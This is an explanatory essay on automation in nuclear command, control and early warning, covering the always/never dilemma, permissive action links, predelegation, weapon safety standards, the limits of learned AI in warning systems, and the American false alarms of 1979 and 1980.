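# Autonomy in Nuclear Delivery and Early Warning: The Always/Never Tradeoff

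## The two demands on a nuclear force and what autonomy means

Autonomy in nuclear delivery and early warning means using machines instead of people for some of the steps between the first sign of an attack and a warhead reaching its target. Nuclear-armed states have automated some of these steps since the Cold War. They face an unusual constraint in doing so, because a nuclear force has to meet two demands and measures that serve one often damage the other.

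The always requirement is that nuclear weapons work whenever a legitimate authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack. The never requirement is that nobody uses them by accident, by mistake or without authority. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, named the conflict between them the always/never dilemma and described it in his book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992).

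The always requirement comes from deterrence, which Cortino and Murphy, in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe as preventing an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer unacceptable harm. The threat has to be believable in the worst case. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Feaver (2017) pointed out that rivals have a strong reason to strike early in a crisis if they think a clever first strike could leave the arsenal unusable. So weakness in meeting the always requirement can itself bring on a war. The never requirement exists because one detonation could set off an exchange that threatens civilisation.

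In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that political leaders had asked the US armed forces "to do the impossible". The leaders wanted commanders to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at any hour of any day, whether the United States had struck first or had just absorbed a catastrophic attack, and never to have a serious accident. Sagan concluded that the commanders had done worse than people knew at the time, but better than anyone should have expected. He blamed the failures he found on the limits of organisations in general rather than on incompetence.

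### Why one demand costs the other

If a launch requires the consent of two officers, a rogue officer cannot fire alone. But if an enemy strike kills one of the two, the survivor cannot carry out even a lawful launch order. In *Pressing the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) found that almost every nuclear-armed state claims to use some version of this two-person rule.

Suppose, hypothetically, that each officer has a 90% chance of being alive and reachable after an attack, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to fire without an order. If launch depends on a single officer, the force can carry out a lawful order 90% of the time. Requiring two officers lowers that to 81%, but it also reduces the chance of a rogue launch from one in a thousand to one in a million. If any two out of five officers can launch, the force can carry out the order more than 99.9% of the time, and the chance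 of a rogue launch rises to about one in 100,000. These figures assume that the officers fail independently, which is no longer true if one warhead can kill all five.

The US land-based missile force uses roughly this kind of rule. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes five two-officer crews for each squadron of 50 missiles. A launch requires codes from higher command and the votes of only two crews, so it could go ahead even if the other six officers refused.

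Predelegation gives subordinate commanders permission in advance. It protects against the loss of the leadership, but a commander who holds such permission must also be able to give an order that looks genuine to everyone below. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, conclude that predelegation favours always at the expense of never. They add civilian control as a third demand, which makes the problem a trilemma.

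Specialists sort such measures into positive and negative control. Positive control ensures that the weapons can be used when the order comes, through measures such as hardened radio links and spare command posts. Negative control blocks or delays use until someone removes the barrier. Examples are the two-person rule and the permissive action link, a lock that needs a code from higher authority. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, connects the two to what happens when a force loses contact with central command. A force that leans towards negative control fails safe, meaning that nothing fires. One that leans towards positive control fails deadly, because whoever holds the weapons can still use them. Feaver uses "fail impotent" for a force that cannot fire when it should. Whether an unfired missile has failed safe or failed impotent therefore depends on whether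 there was a lawful order to fire it.

The US military puts numbers on parts of the always requirement. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examined a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. The instruction defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to commit the weapon. For one airborne radio link, 99% connectivity counts as satisfactory and anything under 96% as unacceptable. Hayes objects that Strategic Command keeps the reliability figure for command procedures separate from its calculation of whether a weapon will reach its target, which leaves the overall probability unknown and may make commanders more confident than they should be. The target calculation also assumes a valid order and has no term for an order that should never have been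 sent.

### When commanders become able to fire

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the legal authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to use them. In most nuclear-armed states, the authority is held at a much higher level than the ability. Feaver's early work divided command systems into assertive ones, which keep control at the centre, and delegative ones, which hand it to officers in the field. Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, objected that this division treats the choice as fixed in time. Every state hands over the ability at some point, because somebody in a silo, a cockpit or a submarine has to deliver the weapon. Arceneaux therefore classified states by when they do it, and added a conditional type between the other two.

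| Type of command | When field commanders gain the ability to fire | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Accident or unauthorised use on any day | United States in the Cold War (Narang) |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Control loosens just as confusion grows | Russia, North Korea (Arceneaux) |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis, or during a war | A first strike may prevent retaliation | China (Arceneaux, Narang) |

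The examples are outsiders' judgements about secret arrangements, and Narang offers some of his as hypotheses. He also puts Pakistan in the middle group. In peacetime Pakistan appears to keep its weapons under tight central control, with their components stored separately. If the Indian army mobilised, Pakistan would have to assemble the weapons and move them out, and from then on the people holding them could probably fire them.

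In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) warns about that switch. An adversary may read the preparations as the start of an attack, and political leaders lose oversight when misperception is most likely. Arceneaux argues that this can make nuclear use more likely even if neither side has crossed the other's stated red lines. Assertive command avoids most of these risks, but a state that chooses it may be unable to answer a first strike.

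### From sensor to delivery vehicle

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state detects attacks and gives orders. The *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), includes both demands in its definition, saying that NC3 ensures authorised use while preventing unauthorised or accidental launches. The United States has the best-documented NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate US systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

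Warning begins with satellites, whose infrared sensors pick up the heat of a large rocket engine almost as soon as it lights. Ground stations pass the data to the warning and command centres. Ground radars detect the missile later, about ten minutes after launch by Knight-Boyle's account, depending on where it was launched.

The next step is assessment, in which officers judge how confident they are that the attack is real. They compare sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar. The official term for this, according to the Congressional Research Service, is "dual phenomenology". Something that causes a false alarm in an infrared sensor, such as an odd reflection, should not also cause one in a radar.

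If the officers still consider the warning credible, they bring in the president, who alone can order nuclear use. Advisers join by secure line if they can be reached. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on command of nuclear forces estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. Ronald Reagan put the time at six minutes.

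The Pentagon's command centre can turn the president's choice into a coded message and send it within about a minute. Crews then check that the message is authentic. Land-based missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines would need around 15 minutes. The delivery vehicle (the missile, aircraft or other carrier) takes the warhead to its target, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

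An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast takes much less. If the radars take ten minutes, the president ten, the message one and the crews two, the total is 23 minutes, which leaves about seven for everything else, including waking people up. Waiting for the radars, the second sensor, leaves less time to decide, and Knight-Boyle warns that a president might act on the satellite data alone to gain time.

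### False alarms, missed attacks and the reason for haste

A false positive is a warning of an attack that is not happening, and a false negative is a real attack that the warning system misses. Acton uses the same terms for a related problem, mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one or the reverse.

False positives threaten the never requirement in a way that locks and codes cannot prevent. If a president believes a false warning and orders a launch, the order is genuine, so every safeguard further down the chain correctly lets it through. False negatives threaten the always requirement because missiles may be destroyed in their silos before anyone decides how to respond.

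Making a detector more sensitive usually means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms. Because nuclear attacks are so rare, most alarms from even a good detector will be false. Suppose a sensor catches 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm one day in a thousand, and the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Over a million days, it will raise about a thousand false alarms and, on average, about one true one. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality must agree, the two will raise a false alarm together about once in a million days, so a confirmed warning is about as likely to be real as false. However, the pair will miss nearly 10% of attacks, compared with 5% for one sensor. Requiring two sensors to agree works like the two-person rule for officers, and it depends just as heavily on the two failing independently.

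The chain is rushed mainly so that a state can launch under attack, which means firing its missiles on warning, before the incoming warheads land. Silos have fixed, known positions, so a state that waits may lose the missiles inside them. A state can instead rely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, which usually depends on submarines at sea or missiles on mobile launchers.

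A secure second strike makes both kinds of error less dangerous. Leaders who doubt a warning can wait to see whether anything explodes, and an undetected attack would not disarm them. It comes closest to resolving the dilemma, but does not resolve it completely. Arceneaux notes that much of the literature on nuclear strategy treats a secure second strike as easy to get and overlooks the command system. A submarine may survive an attack that destroys the leadership and the radio links. Its crew can then launch only if someone gave them permission in advance.

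### What kind of machine, and at which step

Nuclear automation has mostly been rule-based, meaning that a machine follows conditions its designers wrote down. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes decades of such systems in nuclear operations. They alert early-warning operators quickly, retarget missiles, and have run rockets built to transmit launch codes to silos from above. Some act without any human involvement. Feaver's testimony mentions sensing devices in US warheads that prevent a detonation if someone drops or bumps the weapon. Hardly anybody objects to this use of autonomy, which serves the never requirement and requires no judgement.

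Rule-based machines do well in settings their designers foresaw and often badly elsewhere. In learned autonomy, developers specify a learning procedure, and the machine's behaviour comes from large amounts of training data instead of written rules. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, observe that a developer can scrutinise written rules more thoroughly than learned behaviour. No one has data from a real nuclear attack on which to train an early-warning system. Horowitz and colleagues judged in 2019 that machine learning was too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. The technology has advanced a long way since, but the difficulty of inspecting what a machine has learned is a separate objection.

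The other distinction is whether a human is in the loop or on the loop. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until that person decides. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while the person supervises and may intervene. If the person is dead or out of contact, a machine with a human in the loop stops, much as a launch stops when the second officer is missing, while a machine with a human on the loop carries on. A state worried about always will therefore see the attraction of a human on the loop, and one worried about never will want a human in the loop. Even then, the protection is only as good as the person's judgement, which can be weakened by automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output against other evidence.

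Engineers could have removed people entirely from the launch sequence decades ago. Feaver told the Senate committee that every generation of strategic leaders had understood such a system to be "foolhardy in the extreme". Horowitz and colleagues are less sure that all states will continue to think so. They expect states that doubt their own second-strike capability to accept riskier automation, because those states have more to lose from a slow or severed chain of command. They also expect well-designed automation to reduce accidents and give leaders more time. Both expectations can be right because automation can do very different jobs, from checking radar data faster to launching missiles when the leadership falls silent. Assessing a particular system therefore requires knowing which step the machine performs, whether it follows written or learned rules, and what it does when no human answers.

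## Permissive action links: locking the weapon

The permissive action link (PAL) is an automated lock meant to prevent a crew from producing a nuclear explosion without a code from higher authority. The crew can still guard the weapon, load it and even drop it. The United States started fitting PALs in the 1960s, largely because thousands of its weapons were stationed in other countries.

### Weapons on allied soil

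By 1960 the United States had deployed nuclear bombs, missiles and shells among its NATO allies in Europe. American law barred it from sharing custody, so US personnel officially kept the warheads while allied crews operated many of the aircraft and missiles. President Eisenhower had let US custody become very loose. The political scientist Brendan Green, in War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, quotes Eisenhower's description: "We retain titular possession only."

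Members of Congress toured the bases late in 1960 and disliked what they found. Their chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled the trip in September 1962, while General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was testifying at a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). Holifield called American custody a token. He feared sabotage and espionage in countries with unstable governments, and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which local officers would seize the weapons. Gunmen had recently shot through President de Gaulle's car, and Holifield wondered who might come to power in France if another assassination attempt succeeded. During the tour, Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, had suggested an electronic lock whose master control would stay in American hands.

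Kennedy shared the worry. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for PALs were under way. He committed to PALs in June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), or NSAM 160.

The memorandum came with an analysis by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who listed four things a lock might be for, in rising order of difficulty:

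1. stopping a single deranged person;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing American or allied units from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat;
4. making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by the units holding the weapons. Protection against seizure needed more research, so the first PALs were a poor defence against Holifield's colonels.

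Wiesner also offered Kennedy five programmes of different sizes. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. The largest covered every American nuclear weapon dispersed to the European theatre, including those in American hands and those for carrier aircraft. Kennedy chose the largest, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. In March 1963, the U.S. National Security Council memorandum *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

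The Cuban missile crisis took place before permissive action links were in place. In October 1962, Kennedy wanted to be sure that the Jupiter crews in Turkey would not fire at the Soviet Union without his personal authorisation, even if they came under attack, but all he could do was send an order. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* describes him asking an official two days later whether the Joint Chiefs had passed the order on.

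### "Disarmed in effect"

Lemnitzer accepted locks on weapons that foreigners might get at, but he objected to putting them on weapons in purely American custody, and to rushing. He told the committee that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous" and that American troops might find their weapons inoperative because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. The United States could be "disarmed in effect" by its own device. Holifield, whose committee had promoted the lock, largely agreed. He saw no need for it on American ships, where it could cause obstruction or delay. His inspectors had found a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

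The objection combines two different risks: a lock might jam, or it might work while the code fails to arrive. Suppose one lock in a thousand jams. A force of 1,000 weapons loses one of them, which hardly matters. Now suppose all 1,000 depend on a code from one headquarters, and an attack has a 1% chance of destroying that headquarters before it sends the code. The force then has a 1% chance of losing the use of all its weapons at once. An enemy can also try to raise that 1% chance, but it can do little to make locks jam.

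Wiesner reported general agreement that the risk of jamming in such simple equipment would not make the weapons less reliable. He treated the risk of a missing code as a problem of communication and management. Any level of command could hold the code, and any place that could receive an order to fire could presumably receive the code too. If circumstances demanded, the president could release the codes to the American custodians in the field, who would then be as ready as they had been before the locks.

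That answer is fair, but it moves the dilemma to the choice of who holds the code. A code held in Washington gives strong protection but depends on long, fragile communication links. Giving the code to the unit removes that dependence, along with most of the protection. Releasing codes as a crisis deepens would turn the arrangement into Arceneaux's conditional command, with the dangers already described.

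### What Goldsboro had to do with it

On 24 January 1961, four days after Kennedy's inauguration, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two nuclear bombs fell out. According to *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, one bomb broke up when it hit the ground and the other came down under its parachute, almost undamaged. The plane's break-up and the fall had damaged or activated three of the second bomb's four safety mechanisms. The fourth was a switch set to "safe". Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, wrote that this simple switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". He added that shorted wires or human error had left such switches in the wrong position on earlier flights.

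The danger at Goldsboro was that accidental damage would produce the same electrical and physical conditions as a deliberate attack. Some safety devices of the period responded to acceleration or air pressure, which are much the same for a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft as for one dropped on purpose. A PAL is meant to prevent unauthorized use, but the crew at Goldsboro was authorized to carry the weapons and nobody was trying to use one.

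A nuclear weapon needs both safety devices, which protect against accidents, and permissive action links (PALs), which protect against unauthorized use. Either can work perfectly on a weapon that lacks the other. If a mutinous crew had taken off with a bomb that had flawless safety devices but no PAL and dropped it in the normal way, the safety devices would have allowed it to explode, as their designers intended.

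Safety features met the same resistance as locks. Weaver recounts that in the late 1950s Sandia engineers wanted to add sensing devices to missile warheads, but the Army objected because an extra switch could fail when the weapon was needed. The compromise appears in a U.S. Department of Defense manual, whose stated purpose is "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements".

### One in a million

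For years nobody agreed on how safe nuclear weapons had to be. Weaver describes an early Pentagon study which assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limiting the yearly odds to one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. With other estimates, it was unclear whether they applied to one weapon or all of them, whether they covered a year or a lifetime, and whether they already included the odds of an accident occurring.

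Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who chaired the committee linking the armed forces to the bomb makers, ended the muddle in a letter of 14 March 1968. B-52 crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 had by then scattered radioactive material. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces the wording. The Walske criteria limit the probability of a premature nuclear detonation, before the weapon receives its pre-arming signal, as follows:

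| Conditions | Maximum probability | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Warhead lifetime |
| Abnormal, such as a fire or crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | Warhead exposure or accident |

Under a companion rule, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash.

The standard in the second row is counted per accident, so nobody can meet it by arguing that crashes are rare.

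A clean accident record cannot show that a weapon meets this standard. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none with a nuclear detonation. Even if these are generously treated as 32 independent trials of one weapon each, they show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a detonation per accident was below about 9%. Testing is not a practical way to show it either. At the same confidence level, showing that a part fails less than once in a million times takes about three million tests without a failure, and Wolfgang notes that engineers would need far more parts than anyone would ever build for the weapons.

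Sandia's engineers therefore changed their approach to design. They had burned and crushed existing components and found that many did not behave as expected. They filled a room with scorched circuit boards to persuade visiting officials. The new approach aimed to keep stray energy away from the parts that cause detonation, to require an arming signal unlike anything an accident produces, and to ensure that a vital part would fail permanently before the protective barriers did. It also relied on independence, as the two-person rule does. Two independent subsystems that each fail once in a thousand accidents together meet the one-in-a-million standard, and each needs only about 3,000 tests without a failure.

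Weaver warns that complexity makes independence harder to achieve. Adoption of the new safety design was also slow, and in 1990 only half of the American stockpile had it.

### An uneven record

The Minuteman formed the bulk of the US land-based missile force. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later campaigned for nuclear abolition, maintained that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles, had set the missile's unlocking code to eight zeros and left it there. He said its commanders worried less about an unauthorised launch than about anything that might slow down an authorised one. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described asking Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, what he had believed about the missile's locks at the time.

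The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon about it. The Pentagon replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair stood by his claim, citing an unclassified technical manual in which the code switches would normally be set to eight zeros, according to IFLScience's *Your Password May Be Stronger Than US Nuclear Codes*.

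Neither side's evidence settles the dispute. The line in the manual fits Blair's account, but it also fits a resting position that crews changed when a real code arrived. The dates in the press reports, 1962 to 1977, are also doubtful. According to the catalogue entry for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials in August 1963 were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to put PALs on the missile at all. Blair did witness part of the period first-hand, though, and the motive he describes is plausible, because entering a code would delay a force organised to fire within minutes. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, who complained that the planners' system in practice always pushed the president towards launching under attack. If Blair is right, a lock can be installed and pass inspection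 without providing any protection.

Britain did not follow the American example. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force's nuclear bombs, which it retired in 1998, had relied on a simple key, and that British submarine crews could fire without a code from London. The Royal Navy had resisted the idea that its officers needed a code.

American submarines also went without coded locks for decades. A submarine may outlast the government and its radio links, and a crew without the code would then have weapons they could not use. No ally shared the submarines, so the original reason for PALs did not apply. The navy relied on procedures and on the crew. Green cites an expectation that American captains will call back to check an unexpected launch order, and one former captain who said he would insist on a justification.

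*Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Slocombe, 2006) reported that PALs were by then on all deployed US weapons. Slocombe, a former Pentagon policy chief, did not rank the locks above human measures such as screening personnel, requiring several people to act and authenticating every order. He argued that someone with enough time and expertise might defeat a device, while good procedures both help prevent unauthorized use and make it more likely that crews will carry out a genuine order. His point about genuine orders is strong, but procedures depend on the people who run them, and PALs were a response to that weakness.

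### Predelegation and the third demand

While Kennedy was locking weapons in Europe, several American commanders held advance permission to use them. Feaver and Geers trace this predelegation to instructions that Eisenhower approved in 1957 for cases when "the urgency of time and circumstances" ruled out a presidential decision. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, received it during the Cuban missile crisis in case the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. Until Johnson's advisers proposed changes in 1968, a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. The government reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of these permissions in 1976, and whether any remain is not public.

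Predelegation and PALs pull in opposite directions. Permission to fire is worth nothing to a commander who has lost contact with Washington if Washington holds the code, so Feaver and Geers conclude that no lock can stand in the way if predelegation is to work. Wiesner's point that any level of command could hold the code suggests how the two can coexist. If Norstad's headquarters had the code, a lock could stop a pilot or a colonel while leaving Norstad free to act. In effect, the level that holds the code is the lowest level at which permission to fire means anything. (Perimeter, a Soviet system that has its own section below, is a conditional form of predelegation.)

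Civilian control is the third demand in Feaver and Geers's trilemma. Slocombe treats it as containing the other two, since civilians must be able both to prevent use and to bring it about. However, the other two can be met even when civilian control is in doubt. If the president dies in an attack and a general retaliates under valid advance instructions, the weapons have worked when they should and nobody has used them without authority, yet no living civilian made the decision. Feaver and Geers credit predelegation with keeping the legal chain intact, because the instructions stand in for the order the president would have given, but they concede that political control in practice would pass to the military very quickly. Eisenhower was uneasy about predelegation. At a 1958 meeting on permission to fire nuclear air-defence weapons, he cited Clausewitz on war as a political act and said to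 expect the civil authorities to seek control.

Tighter political control has its own risks. Green describes how the Soviet Union required several people to authorise a launch. When the CIA learned of this in 1977, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, remarked that the three men involved could take "no separate vacations". Soviet officers doubted that the command system would survive an attack, so this safeguard against hasty use by leaders added to the military pressure for speed, and the General Staff pushed hard for the ability to launch on warning.

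### A function narrow enough to test

PALs won acceptance, despite the fear of lost codes, partly because their function is so limited. A PAL allows the weapon to arm only when the right code is entered. Engineers can test that the weapon can arm with the code and cannot arm without it, and officers who disagree about nuclear strategy can still agree on whether a lock has passed. The lock is not designed to assess whether an order is wise or a warning is true. People must still make the difficult decision of who holds the code, and they can change that decision without redesigning the device.

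Anyone who proposes numerical limits like Walske's for AI would have to deal with two problems. The first is that testing covers only the inputs testers think to supply. Software can be put through three million trials more easily than hardware, but for a component that recognises incoming missiles, the inputs would be simulations and past false alarms. Sandia's engineers faced a similar problem with accidents nobody had imagined, and solved it by building parts whose physical failure leaves the weapon inoperable, whatever the accident. A learned classifier has no obvious counterpart to a part that melts at a known temperature. The second problem is that multiplying small probabilities is harder to justify for learned systems, because two systems trained on similar data may well make the same mistake.

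The answer also depends on the component's job. A learned program that flags worn parts for a technician could probably pass, since the technician can check each flag and existing inspections would still be in place if the program missed a fault. Early warning is much harder. Designers can build a lock so that the weapon stays inert if the lock fails, which is the right outcome unless there is a valid order to fire. A warning system has no such default, because a failure could hide a real attack or raise a false alarm.

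## The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Between October 1979 and June 1980, the American warning system raised several false alarms serious enough for senior officers to confer by telephone. On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack appeared on live warning screens. On 3 and 6 June 1980, a failing chip caused screens to display missile counts that kept changing. In both episodes the satellites and radars worked properly, and the error arose in the computers that handled the warnings.

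The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, gathered the sensor data. It sent its results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and a backup centre in Maryland. If something looked odd, duty officers at the four posts held a conference. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described three levels of conference and counted them:

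| Conference | Who joins | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | The president | 0 | 0 |

By 1980 the officers were holding about 12 routine conferences a day. Some followed a change in a sensor's position, and others followed natural sources of heat that resembled a rocket. Possible threats came up about twice a week. Hart and Goldwater attributed the volume to how sensitive the satellites had to be. NORAD also told them that computer or communications faults sent out false information two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records.

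### What agreement between sensors can settle

Officers relied on the rule that no one should believe an alarm until satellites and radars agreed. The two threat assessment conferences that began with real sensor readings show the uses and limits of this rule.

On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile from a submarine. The Pentagon called William Odom, a military aide at the White House, at four in the morning. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that one of three West Coast radars had reported the launch "with high confidence". He found the call "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. A second type of sensor can expose this kind of mistake.

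The March 1980 conference differed from the others because the missiles were real. Soviet forces fired them from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the predicted landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the conference ended after five minutes, once the officers knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. Even if satellites and radars had agreed perfectly that the missiles existed, the officers would still have needed to know where they were going.

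In November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors showed no attack. That helped only because some officers could see sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. Hart and Goldwater explained that the satellites and the main radars watching for submarine missiles fed all four command posts directly. Data from the other sensors, including the northern radars that would track land-based missiles, went only to NORAD, and the other posts depended on NORAD's version of it.

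### 9 November 1979: a simulated attack

The screens showed a mass attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. NORAD's computers passed such warnings on automatically, so other command centres received the false one too. An officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, although neither President Carter nor Harold Brown, the defence secretary, was aboard. Brown sent Carter an account of the false alarm, which Odom forwarded with his memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

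Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the warning could not be right. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine missiles, but the radars that should have been tracking them detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Both systems were working. Brown wrote that the officers judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight minutes for NORAD to be confident that no attack was under way. Either delay would use up most of the time a president has to decide.

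Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, wrote that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown's version seems more likely, since he was writing secretly, within two weeks of the alarm, to a president who could easily have checked.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this explanation. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion. Staff were using software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's new computers, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, reported that his investigators could not reproduce the failure and that he did not know whether human error,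 computer error or both had caused it. Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. Afterwards, the Air Force set up a separate test centre for $16 million.

### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

The next fault first appeared on 28 May, when for six seconds the display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles and the one at the backup centre showed 9,000. NORAD began a technical inquiry, but nobody took any alert action.

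At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and soon afterwards 200. Its officers rang NORAD, which saw nothing. Even so, in less than two minutes the duty controller had ordered crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. The command could do this by itself. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a research site, points out that the command had its own procedure, parallel to the conferences, for protecting its forces even when data were ambiguous. After the display cleared, the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard.

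Six minutes after the first display, Strategic Air Command saw false missiles again, this time 2,020 of them. At twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen began to show 200, and then 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already. Brown reported this sequence to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The airborne command post near Washington taxied into position and waited, according to a fact sheet that Carter read on 5 June. The episode lasted 33 minutes.

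The officers concluded that the data were false because no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

On the afternoon of 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning returned. Strategic Air Command's displays showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the backup centre's showed 2,020. Crews started their engines again. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's General Accounting Office, lists this as a fifth threat assessment conference. But the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on the day of the alert, places it below that level, which supports the senators' count of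 four.

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the device that assembled NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly sent the other posts test messages to check that its lines were open. These had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so it showed no attack, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts. The diagnosis is probably right, but according to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

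NORAD gave test messages their own format and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. According to *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), new rules also kept Strategic Air Command from moving its forces until NORAD expressed at least medium confidence in a warning or a sensor confirmed it directly. The rules protected against another faulty chip, but if a real attack had cut the sensor links, the bombers would have lost time waiting.

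### Two theories of dangerous systems

High-reliability theory grew out of research on organisations that do hazardous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Its supporters attribute this record to independent backups, constant training and a habit of learning from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow, however, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and whose steps follow one another too quickly for people to intervene. Adding a safeguard can increase the risk, because it adds parts that can interact. Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety*, and his cases include the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

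The alarms support high-reliability theory. Separate data routes exposed both errors. Trained officers distrusted their screens within minutes, and they had learned something from the first alarm, since no fighters took off in June. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had corrected the machines' errors.

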